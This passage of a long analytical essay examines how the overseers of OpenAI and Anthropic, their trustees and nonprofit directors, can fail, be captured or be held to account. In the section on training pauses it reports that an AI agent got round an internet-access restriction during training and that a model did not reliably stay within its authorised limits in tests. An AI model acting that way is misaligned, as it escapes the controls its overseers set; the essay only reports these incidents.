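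It is hard to say how much the directors cost Unilever. The company lost almost $10 billion of its roughly $150 billion market value in a short period around the announcement. But it published disappointing results the same week, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. New York's pension fund owned $111 million of Unilever shares, less than 0.1% of the company, so its decision to sell probably had little effect on the price.

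Alan Jope, Unilever's chief executive, announced in September 2022 that he would retire. The ice cream dispute brought Unilever lawsuits and bad publicity, and it may have contributed to his departure, but by then he had also failed to buy the drug company GSK's consumer health business, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz had joined the board.

### Ice cream and public danger

A bad decision about where to sell ice cream can cost investors money and offend many people, but it cannot cause the kind of accident that OpenAI's and Anthropic's guardians are supposed to prevent. When missing a danger would do great harm, guardians should be willing to raise more false alarms.

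Suppose that stopping an AI release costs $10 billion, and that the accident it might prevent would cost $1 trillion. If the guardians can reliably stop the release, they should do so whenever the chance of an accident is above 1%. This means they would often stop harmless releases. But if an attempt costs $10 billion whether or not it works, and has only a one-in-ten chance of working, the chance of an accident must be above 10% to justify it. Higher stakes justify intervening on weaker evidence, but only if the guardians have a reasonable chance of success, and OpenAI's directors badly overestimated their chance.

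Fried and Reiter accept that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity. They do not claim to know whether society is better off with fully insulated guardians at OpenAI. They also argue that guardians at one or two companies may achieve little, because competitors will take up any profitable project the guardians stop.

Vague missions are a concern at AI companies too. The founding documents of the Ben & Jerry's board required a "progressive, nonpartisan" social mission consistent with the company's past, which had centred on causes such as sustainable farming and charity. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors went beyond this when they took a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A duty to benefit all of humanity gives OpenAI's directors much more room for interpretation.

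### Did OpenAI's directors have too little power?

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but little other power to enforce the decision. Microsoft had the money to hire OpenAI's staff, and the staff had the knowledge that made the company valuable, so neither needed a vote to force the directors out. The directors had not warned or consulted the people whose support they would need, and OpenAI had three chief executives in three days. While the dispute lasted, the directors gave no public example of the dishonesty they alleged, so staff had to choose between a leader they knew and a board that would not explain its decision. Toner described her examples publicly only six months later.

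On this view, the people with a financial stake won. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals", answerable only to themselves, but pressure from staff and investors, who had no vote, forced out three of the four directors within days.

The case of Ben & Jerry's offers some support for this view. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that the company's two-tier structure exposed it to a parent company that had different aims and faced no check on its power.

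Magnum later strengthened that case when it removed the independent directors by changing the rules on who could serve. Fried and Reiter respond that the courts may still find the removal unlawful, and that for more than four years everyone involved had treated the directors as impossible to remove.

The role of money at OpenAI is easy to exaggerate. Employees may have signed the letter because they admired Altman, feared the company would collapse or did not want to be the only one who refused. The number of signatures is not evidence for one motive over another.

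A better explanation might not have saved the board either. Toner described several incidents that had damaged the directors' trust over time, and a popular chief executive could have disputed each of them. If the directors had warned Microsoft, Altman might have heard about it and organised his defence before they voted.

In both explanations, the directors misjudged how others would react. Fried and Reiter would say that people whom investors cannot dismiss have too little reason to think about such reactions. The other explanation is that the directors lacked preparation and support, which owning shares would not have given them. WilmerHale found that they did not expect to destabilise the company, which is consistent with either explanation.

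### What would happen in another dispute?

Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's guardians to repeat the events of 2023 soon. New people hold the seats. Holding OpenAI back would also protect the public less than before, because competitors have caught up and engineers could take a cancelled project to another company. The Foundation also has more money to give away when OpenAI does well. For now, Fried and Reiter think the guardians may be tempted to put profit or growth ahead of the mission.

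Fried and Reiter expect the risk of another crisis to grow in the long run, because nobody can predict who will hold the seats or what those people will care about. Nobody in 2000 expected the Ben & Jerry's board to fight Unilever over the West Bank. They think a crisis is much less likely at Anthropic, because the override clause discourages the trustees and their directors from going too far. They expect any other company that appoints guardians to adopt a similar clause.

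If the directors' main weakness in 2023 was a lack of support, the outcome of the next dispute will depend more on the guardians' allies than on who can vote them out. Guardians who suddenly dismiss a popular chief executive without giving reasons would probably lose again at either company. They would have a better chance if they delayed a single model, explained the test results and had the support of senior researchers or a state attorney general. Staff would also accept a delay more readily than a new leader.

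| Possible dispute | If insulation is the main problem | If lack of support is the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Guardians dismiss a popular chief executive without warning | They harm investors and probably the mission | They lose to staff and investors |
| Guardians with evidence and allies delay one model | They may still misjudge the risk, and no investor can correct them | They have a good chance of succeeding and keeping their seats |
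| Shareholders gain the power to remove the guardians | Crises become less likely, but guardians may do too little | Guardians become weaker still, and preparation matters even more |

Another sudden dismissal that ended in defeat would fit both explanations, so a carefully prepared delay would be a better test. Fried and Reiter's view would gain support if guardians with good evidence and strong allies still damaged both the company and its mission, and lose support if the guardians stopped a dangerous release and kept their seats. Outsiders might not hear about such a success, however, because the company might settle the dispute in private.

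## How can a disinterested body still be captured?

OpenAI's directors lost an open fight in 2023, but a board can also lose its independence quietly. An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the people it oversees, or one faction, instead of its purpose. This doesn't require bribery and often involves no bad faith. The overseers keep their seats, and most would sincerely deny that anything had changed. Capture is hard to prove because a captured board and a satisfied one both approve most of what management proposes.

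### Who supplies the information

Part-time trustees cannot test an AI model themselves. Anthropic's trustees learn much of what they know about risk through the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for preventing catastrophes. Under the July 2026 version, the company's own experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, approve the report and decide whether the company's plans can go ahead. They then send the report and their decision to the board and the Trust.

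The trustees therefore usually hear about a judgment after management has made it. They receive the report together with the internal criticism of it, which should help them spot a weak argument. The board gets a quarterly update on staff complaints that the company is breaking the policy, but the policy doesn't guarantee the Trust one. Anthropic's registration statement lists Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as the board's chair. A chair normally has a large say in what directors discuss.

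Trustees can misjudge a decision even when management hides nothing. In February 2026, in the log of policy changes it has kept since 2023, Anthropic (2023) admitted that it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had reached a worrying level of skill at AI research. Doing so took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." A trustee who reads only the conclusion may not realise how close the decision was. OpenAI's directors had a more basic problem in 2022, when they learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards.

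As a partial remedy, Anthropic's trustees have been able since April 2026 to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. The reviewers see nearly everything, but they may receive the report a week after the trustees do and then have 30 days to comment, so the trustees might have to form a view a month before they hear an independent one. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier. A trustee would also have to suspect a problem before asking for a review that the policy does not already require.

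### A say in the choice, and a job afterwards

Anthropic states that the trustees select new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic." Even this mild influence can change who gets the seats. Suppose half of all qualified candidates would stand up to management and half would not. Suppose also that the trustees always have two finalists, management always prefers the more compliant one, and the trustees always agree. A candidate who would stand up to management then gets the seat only if both finalists would, which happens one time in four. On average, a five-member Trust would have 1.25 such members, instead of 2.5 without management's influence, even if management never vetoed anyone. The true effect is probably smaller, because real managers cannot always tell which candidates are compliant, and some want a strong overseer.

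An overseer may also hope to work for the company later. When Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026, Anthropic quoted his praise for its leadership's "genuine commitment" to thinking about AI's effects on society. In August he moved straight from overseeing the company to working for it as an executive. He was well qualified, and there is no evidence that the prospect of the job affected his work as a trustee. But governments often make officials wait before joining a business they have regulated, so that nobody has to wonder whether they had the job in mind while regulating it.

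### Friends and shared beliefs

People are slow to suspect their friends. Leading effective altruists kept trusting Bankman-Fried after former colleagues had warned them about him, even though they had no shares in his companies.

Anthropic's policy guards against personal ties between the company and the people who review its Risk Reports. Neither the reviewers nor anyone above them in their organisation's chain of command can be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The policy does not apply this test to the trustees. Their own conflict rules are probably in the trust agreement, which was still undisclosed in late October, so outsiders cannot check whether they are as strict.

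Trustees with no financial stake can still be captured by a belief they share with the company, and no rule can exclude that. Many people at Anthropic think the world is safer if a careful company is among the leaders in AI. A trustee who agrees can come to see more revenue, more chips and faster releases as safety measures, because they keep the careful company in front. Mowshowitz interprets the registration statement to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Many safety researchers consider pursuing this one of the most dangerous things a developer can do, but a trustee could approve it and still feel just as committed to safety.

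The belief may be correct, and holding it does not by itself mean that a trustee has been captured. But it would be a bad sign if she thought the argument justified every launch she could describe.

### Staff and suppliers who own shares

Hart and Zingales used the idea of amoral drift to explain how the threat of a takeover pushes a public-spirited company towards profit. In 2025, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no public shareholders at the time. It concluded that both companies had guarded against the wrong people, weakening ordinary shareholders but giving large stakes to "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers they cannot do without.

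The argument starts from an AI start-up's shortage of cash. The company needs scarce engineers and enormous amounts of computing power, which it cannot fully fund from its earnings. Banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays partly in shares.

Owning shares gives these people a reason to favor risk. Suppose a risky strategy has an even chance of tripling the company's value or destroying it. An engineer who receives only a salary gains nothing if the value triples and may lose her job if the company fails, so she would prefer a safer strategy. An engineer who also has $1 million in shares would have $1.5 million on average if the company took the risk. If the company failed, she could quickly find work elsewhere, because other AI companies are hiring. Suppliers with shares face a similar choice.

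Engineers can also stop the company by leaving, and its supplier can stop it by switching off the computers, whereas a shareholder who sells can't. Rules that protect a board from shareholders don't protect it from these threats.

The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI. Its valuation in sales of employees' shares rose from $29 billion to about $80 billion in a year. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this a gain of nearly 300%, but the correct figure is about 176%. Microsoft is thought to have made much of its investment as credit for its cloud computing service, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. In the staff revolt of 2023, the board gave way to combined pressure from employees and Microsoft. *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that its account of their motives is partly speculation, but predicts that both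 companies will probably drift towards maximising profit and that organising as a public benefit corporation (PBC) will not prevent it.

### How the prediction has held up

Some later events strengthen the argument. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, the company has given one group of superstakeholders a formal vote over the body meant to restrain them.

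Suppliers have less direct influence. Amazon and Google have no general vote, and no supplier is known to have used its contract to pressure the company. But the contracts may create pressure without any action by the suppliers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Before the share sale it had $131 billion on hand, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue. They probably fall due over many years, and revenue had grown by 45% in three months, so the company is not about to go bankrupt. But it has to keep increasing its sales to meet its commitments, and a long pause for safety would cut its income while the payments still came due.

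Other events count against the argument, which rested on the assumption that AI companies pay in shares because they have little else to offer. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, had spent very little of it, and had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year. It can afford to pay its staff more in cash if it wants them to worry less about the share price. The listing also has not brought the takeover threat that worried Hart and Zingales, because a bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the Trust's directors.

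The two companies have also sometimes chosen caution over sales. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and let only a few dozen organisations test it, according to Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*. OpenAI shelved a model in September.

Neither decision refutes the prediction, because caution can be good business. If customers used a company's model to attack a bank, the company could face lawsuits and lose other customers. But if we count every release as drift and every delay as prudent business, no evidence could count against the theory. A fairer test would be an expensive delay while a rival was ready to take the customers and the staff could see the delay reducing the value of their shares. OpenAI's decision in September comes closest to that.

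The theory also leaves out much of what drives these companies. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, partly on the reasoning that competitors were racing ahead. Google, one of those competitors, is also a shareholder and supplier, but competitive pressure does not depend on who owns the shares. A company owned entirely by a charity and staffed by volunteers might have faced the same pressure. *Amoral Drift* identified two powerful groups that boards had neglected, but the events of 2026 do not show that profit always overrides other aims.

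### Pressure from governments

A government can simultaneously be an AI company's customer, its regulator and the authority that decides who may use a dangerous model. Overseers may give way to it because they fear for the company, or because they know and admire the officials involved. Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Lichtenberg notes that Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. Such people understand military risks better than most trustees would, but they may also find it harder to object when what the United States wants differs from what would benefit humanity.

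The American government's influence evidently extended to who could use Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, a private company. In *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported on 26 June 2026 that the government had opened the model to a group of companies, the same day OpenAI gave a new model a limited release.

This is not necessarily capture, because an elected government has a better claim than five trustees to decide who gets a tool that could be used for cyberattacks, and it may be more cautious than the company. The risk is that trustees stop asking whether the mission requires something the government does not want. Anthropic as a company has not always done what the government wanted. It was suing the Pentagon that spring over how the military could use its technology, although Mint also described Amodei as trying to repair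 relations with the Trump administration and expected Mythos to help.

### Gifts from the founders

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements "designed to insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic." A trustee who owns no shares can still have an indirect interest if her employer, or a cause she cares about, would benefit from the company's success.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the offer price, those pledges are worth about $16 billion per founder and $112 billion in total. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another $70 billion. All four trustees in office at the time of the share sale had ties to institutions that accept donations: Shah runs a global health charity, Fontaine runs a think tank, Bernanke is at Brookings, and Stubbs is at Harvard.

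A trustee might run a charity that hopes to receive 0.1% of the founders' money, or $112 million. A safety delay that cut the share price by a fifth would reduce the hoped-for gift by about $22 million, although the trustee herself would lose nothing. She might worry more about the founders' goodwill, because a charity that angers them may get nothing, while a shareholder who angers them still owns her shares. In this respect, a hoped-for gift could compromise a trustee more than shares would.

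The pledges, the Fund and the trustees' jobs are documented, but no gift from the founders or the Fund to a sitting trustee's employer has been established. Fontaine's think tank received grants from Open Philanthropy, but that money came from Moskovitz, not Anthropic's founders. A trustee's cause can also benefit without any payment to the trustee's employer. If a founder gave billions to global health, the gift would help Shah's life's work even if Shah's own charity received none of it.

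Little is public about how Anthropic handles such conflicts. Matheny left the Trust in 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, so at least one trustee has left over a possible conflict with an employer's interests. Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers is more detailed. It bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports, and Anthropic wants reviewers whose income does not depend entirely on AI developers. A think tank hoping for a donation might still qualify, because that would not usually count as a financial interest.

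The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem in a more certain form, because its endowment shrinks whenever the company's value falls. But its directors do not have to stay on good terms with a donor to keep the money. An Anthropic trustee who runs a charity might be afraid of offending Dario Amodei, while an OpenAI director has more reason to fear a fall in the company's value, whoever causes it.

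Directors can also have interests elsewhere in the industry. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* mentions that Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, has another company, Sierra, which makes a product for businesses. The product is built on AI, so Taylor can gain from the spread of AI without owning shares in OpenAI. The conflict-of-interest rule OpenAI published in 2019 concerned directors with a stake in OpenAI itself and would not obviously have covered this.

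### Anthropic's pause pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise not to train or release a model unless it had adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger that would stop training past a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. A board member wrote that the new system was more flexible than binding the company in advance, and an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead."

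Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can already make such a case, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. In the remaining case, which is the most likely, several companies are close together and some are careless, and Anthropic may pause but does not have to.

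Since 2023, the board has had to consult the trustees before approving changes to the policy. If Anthropic followed this procedure, the trustees knew about this change in advance and had a chance to object. The public record does not show what they advised, and the consultation may have been anything from a phone call to months of argument. Only three trustees were in office, and one of them had joined the month before. The directors they had elected did not yet have a majority on the board.

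One part of the new policy gave the trustees more power. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report when the company argues that its model adds little danger because competitors' models are nearly as dangerous. For example, if the industry already creates a 5% chance of a disaster and Anthropic's new model would raise it to 5.1%, the company could describe its own contribution as only 0.1 percentage points. A company in a race will find this argument the most tempting, so this is a sensible place for a check.

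The check has gaps. It applies only if the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who works for the company, decides how to interpret the policy. Risk Reports come out every few months rather than with each new model, so the trustees could be asked to approve a report on models that customers are already using. The trustees' power also comes from a company policy, which the board can change after consulting them again.

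Two months later the company gave the Trust its powers over outside reviews and a formal right to regular briefings. If management had captured the trustees, it would have had little reason to do this, except perhaps for appearance's sake. The trustees may have asked for these powers in return for accepting the February change, but that is a guess.

### The Pentagon, the training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

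Less is known about the Trust's part in the dispute with the Pentagon. Mint reports that Anthropic filed the lawsuit, and a company can normally sue without asking the people who elect its directors. The trustees had chosen Fontaine, a national security expert, the year before, so it would have been odd for the company not to ask his opinion. It is not established whether the company did, or whether the trustees approved of the lawsuit.

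OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training and other work with its most capable models, after an AI agent got round a restriction on internet access during a training run. Later that month, journalists revealed that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

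The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, so it could have ordered the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It is unclear whether the committee could have ordered the pauses, because a training run is not a release. For all three decisions, it is not established whether the committee gave an order, approved management's plan or only heard about the decision.

The lack of a public record is weak evidence of capture, because boards rarely publish what they discuss. The committee may have demanded the decision in private. Management may have shelved the model because it expected the committee to block it, in which case the veto worked without being used. Or management may have decided on its own, and the committee may have had nothing to add. All three would look the same in a news report, so only the committee's minutes or an account from someone who was present could show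 which one happened.

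## To whom do these people answer?

Trustees and directors answer to anyone who can demand reasons for a decision and act if the reasons are bad. At Anthropic and OpenAI, that group includes their colleagues, some shareholders and, in OpenAI's case, two state attorneys general. It mostly excludes the public, although both companies say their work is meant to benefit humanity.

### Colleagues

Anthropic's trustees answer first to one another. Morley and colleagues say the one-year terms are meant to let trustees' peers re-evaluate them often. Shah has kept his seat through every such review since 2023. Bahl and Robinson left when their terms ended in January 2026, which could have been their own decision or their colleagues'. Trustees who review one another are more likely to notice a colleague who stops reading the papers than a mistake they all share.

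The trustees are also entitled, on request, to any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, though the company may withhold material to protect customers' secrets or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

The four directors whom the Trust elects answer to it, but one of them also answers to the founders. The Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that this director also needs approval from the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Trust needs the committee's consent to remove that director too, so it can dismiss only three of the seven directors on its own. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concluded that trustees who disagree with the board would have to go through the effort of removing directors and "may not be able to remove a majority."

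Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the Trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to Reuters.

### What a shareholder can ask a court to do

Google's 2004 IPO prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which was not legally binding. Anthropic and OpenAI Group have put their purposes in their charters, and Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) gives those purposes some legal force.

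Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, a PBC's directors must balance the three interests described earlier, but they owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. If criminals used a model to shut down a town's hospital, the town could not sue the directors for giving its safety too little weight. It could still sue the company for negligence, but only after the damage had happened.

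Section 367 limits who may sue over the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, at least 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing has therefore made such a lawsuit far easier to start. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company is worth $30 billion, which only a few giant investors could have put together. Plaintiffs now need only $2 million in shares between them, so a hundred people with $20,000 each could qualify. In *SEC Form 4*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Rao (2026), reported selling shares at about $90 on 27 November. At that price, $2 million is about 22,200 shares. OpenAI is still unlisted, so its investors need the full 2%, or about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation given in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit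 against OpenAI*.

Plaintiffs who sue on the company's behalf must also have owned shares when the directors made the decision. They must either first ask the board to act or show that asking would be pointless.

The court then applies a lenient test. Directors have done their duty if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and did not make a decision "such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in striking the balance.

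Suppose Anthropic's directors release a model early because a delay would cost $2 billion, and a shareholder sues, claiming they gave too little weight to the public's interests. If the directors read the test results and debated them, they will almost certainly win, even if the judge would have chosen the delay. If they never asked for the results, the shareholder has a serious claim.

The test also protects directors who put the public first. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong man to police public debate. He offered so much more than the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, they had a duty to accept. Directors of a PBC could have weighed their doubts about him against the price.

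Losing in court would rarely cost the directors money. Delaware companies usually protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and balancing competing interests badly counts as no more than carelessness unless a director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A judge could still order the company to stop or reconsider. But a shareholder has less reason to sue if winning may lower the value of her shares.

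### What else the listing changes

Buyers of listed shares can also sue for their losses under federal securities law, with no minimum holding, if a company misleads them in its prospectus, for instance about how independent its overseers are. The compensation goes to investors for the fall in their shares' value, even if the deception mainly endangered other people.

Other shareholders have more influence through lawsuits than through votes, because the founders' 50.1% of the vote outweighs theirs. Management also controls the votes of two charities, because Dario Amodei votes their shares, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

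Even without a vote, a large funder can have more influence. Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If it does, Anthropic's managers will have to answer to Google for missing those targets. Nobody is known to have tied a similar sum to a safety target.

Gadinis expects the listing to bring out much more information, partly because securities law requires it and partly because companies want investors' trust. He thinks this could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. But investors will mostly ask about things that affect the share price, which may not include a small chance of a disaster in ten years.

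### Who can take the trustees to court

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue a neglectful trustee, so that right belongs to the company and to groups of long-standing stockholders. The unpublished agreement specifies how large a stake the stockholders need. Morley and colleagues list no one else who can enforce the trust.

Both enforcers, the company and its investors, are parties the Trust is supposed to restrain, and this affects which failures are likely to reach a court. The Trust's purpose matches the company's, so the trustees must see that Anthropic pursues both profit and its mission. An investor could sue trustees who ignored profit. But suppose the trustees neglected the mission by leaving a director's seat empty while the company rushed out a risky model. Either the company would have to sue them for failing to restrain it, or investors would have to seek a delay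 that might cost them money. An investor who cared about safety might sue, if her group owned enough shares.

### The attorneys general

A state's attorney general, who enforces a charity's purpose for the public, can ask a court to block a transaction, recover the charity's assets or remove its directors. *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (Tallarita, 2024) warns that these officials are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. OpenAI got their attention because it could not easily reorganise without them.

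Under OpenAI's first plan, its nonprofit would have sold its control of the company. Vox's *Who should control OpenAI?* (2025) put the likely price in the tens of billions of dollars. In an open letter, legal scholars, several Nobel prizewinners and former OpenAI employees argued that the power to make rules for a leading AI laboratory was worth more to the nonprofit's mission than any sum of money, and that selling it would be illegal. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Most of the signatories could not have sued, but they could try to persuade officials with the power to do so.

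Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Rob Bonta, California's, let the reorganisation go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI gave them a series of undertakings. These secured the Foundation's control of the company's board, its committee's veto over releases and the directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety and security. OpenAI also agreed that:

- within a year, the Foundation would have at least two directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who did not sit on the company's board;
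- the company would continue its work to reduce risks to teenagers;
- the attorney general of Delaware would receive advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance;
- OpenAI would remain in California.

An attorney general can check the rule about two separate directors by comparing two lists of names. It is much harder to check whether directors thought only about the mission. If they approve a launch and record in the minutes that it will help humanity, an outsider would need emails or a witness to show that the directors were thinking about revenue.

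The arrangement does give some members of the public a representative they can replace. Voters in Delaware and California elect their attorney general every four years. People elsewhere have no such vote, although the mission covers them too.

Anthropic was never a charity, so it did not have to satisfy an attorney general before it took in investors, and no attorney general supervises its Trust. But Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of any Delaware corporation that abuses its powers. Revocation would end the company's legal existence, so it is poorly suited to resolving a dispute over a launch date.

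### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission himself. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and argued that the money created a charitable trust, a duty to use it only for the charity's purpose. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and sued again in federal court in August.

The jury considered Musk's three claims: that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached the trust, that they had enriched themselves unjustly, and that Microsoft had helped. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the restructuring. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he also asked the court to make OpenAI pay its own nonprofit more than $130 billion, while CBS News puts his demand at $150 billion.

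OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue over the trust because much of his money had reached OpenAI through intermediaries, including a charitable fund that donors use to pass on gifts. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument and let the case go to trial. A donor who attaches a purpose to a gift may therefore have a right to sue that the general public lacks. The ruling did not settle whether Musk had attached a purpose to his gifts.

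The trial lasted three weeks. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with OpenAI's for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, that he had pushed for a for-profit company himself, and that he had waited to sue until he owned a competitor.

The dispute ended on whether Musk had sued in time. A claim for breach of a charitable trust had to be filed within three years and one for unjust enrichment within two, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Counting back from the federal lawsuit gives cut-off dates of August 2021 and August 2022. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists the same dates, along with November 2021 for the remaining claim. A claim was too late if the harm to Musk came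 before its cut-off date. He testified that he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it. Musk complained that he had lost "on a calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. His company xAI pursued an appeal that summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

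Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, but the verdict shows how poorly private lawsuits work against gradual change. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, when investors' returns were still capped and a donor might have trusted the nonprofit to stay in charge. By the time the change looked serious to Musk, he had missed the deadline to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case.

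OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor." Musk's motives may well have been mixed, but Tallarita would not necessarily count that against the method. He borrows James Madison's advice that ambition must counteract ambition, and argues that AI companies should give outsiders both the legal power and a selfish reason to enforce the mission. A rival with billions of dollars will pay for lawyers when a disinterested citizen would not. But a rival may also ask for remedies that serve its own interests.

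The case forced disclosures that no board had made voluntarily. Gold and Delouya describe hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes, including Brockman's diaries.

### Regulators

Regulators can punish a company no matter who approved the decision. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish their rules for managing catastrophic risks, follow those rules and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the publicity would probably harm it more than the fine.

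The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reviewed Anthropic's prospectus before the listing. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (Legal 500, 2026), a lawyer's commentary, compares the seven drafts. A claim of "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" appeared in the first draft but not the last. The lawyer attributes such cuts to the SEC's staff, though the staff's letters were not yet public. The staff's job is to see that investors get accurate information, so they can make a company remove an exaggerated claim about sales, but they do not judge whether its models are safe enough for everyone else.

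### Nobody elected them

Even perfect enforcement would only hold the guardians to a purpose that a company wrote for itself. Some critics ask what gives a few private citizens the right to weigh risks for humanity at all.

Suppose a board approves a model that its experts give a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, and the model may save many more lives through medical research. Even if the board calculated correctly, the people in danger never agreed to the risk and had no vote on who would decide whether to take it. They might also have weighed the harms and benefits differently. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" may not ask the right questions about what the public benefit is or how to measure it.

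Defenders can reply that the public does not elect ordinary directors or founders either. Without guardians, a private board would still make the decision, with profit in mind. That is a good answer to someone who would prefer an ordinary board, but not to someone who wants a government to decide. Novartis, the drug company that Narasimhan runs, must convince the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it in the United States, but Congress has not created a comparable agency for AI models.

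The reply also works better for guardians who stop a launch than for those who approve one, because it takes less authority to stop a company from endangering strangers than to endanger them on its behalf. But delay can also harm people. A patient might die waiting for a treatment the model would have helped to find, and guardians who reject a 1-in-10,000 risk are still making a choice for that patient.

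### The comparison with central banks and courts

Democracies keep some decisions away from voters. Politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to their successors, so many countries let an independent central bank set the rate. Judges have secure posts so they can rule against the government. An AI company faces a similar temptation to release a model early and leave the consequences to others, which is a reason to give the decision to people who do not gain from the release.

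Bernanke was a public official with a mandate from Congress when he chaired the Federal Reserve, but as a trustee he holds a private appointment.

| | Federal Reserve | Federal courts | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints** | The president, with the Senate's consent, appoints the governors | The president, with the Senate's consent | The sitting trustees, after consulting the company | The sitting directors |
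| **Source of the mandate** | An act of Congress | The Constitution and acts of Congress | An agreement that Anthropic helped to write | The nonprofit's charter and undertakings to attorneys general |
| **Public reasons** | A statement after each interest-rate meeting and minutes three weeks later | Written opinions in important cases | No known duty to publish any | No general duty to explain decisions about models |
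| **Who can change the rules** | Congress | Congress, within the Constitution | Probably the founders and employees together, through the override clause | The directors, subject to the attorneys general |

The guardians do poorly on all three tests of a legitimate independent body: a legal mandate, public reasons for its decisions, and an appointing authority that voters can replace. OpenAI's guardians do somewhat better, because elected officials negotiated part of their mandate and can enforce it.

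Delaware's elected legislators created the public benefit corporation and authorised purpose trusts, but they only permitted companies to use these forms. They did not choose Anthropic's trustees or tell them how much risk to accept, whereas Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The Federal Reserve defines stable prices as 2% inflation, so anyone can see when it misses its target, but nobody has an equivalent figure for the long-term benefit of humanity.

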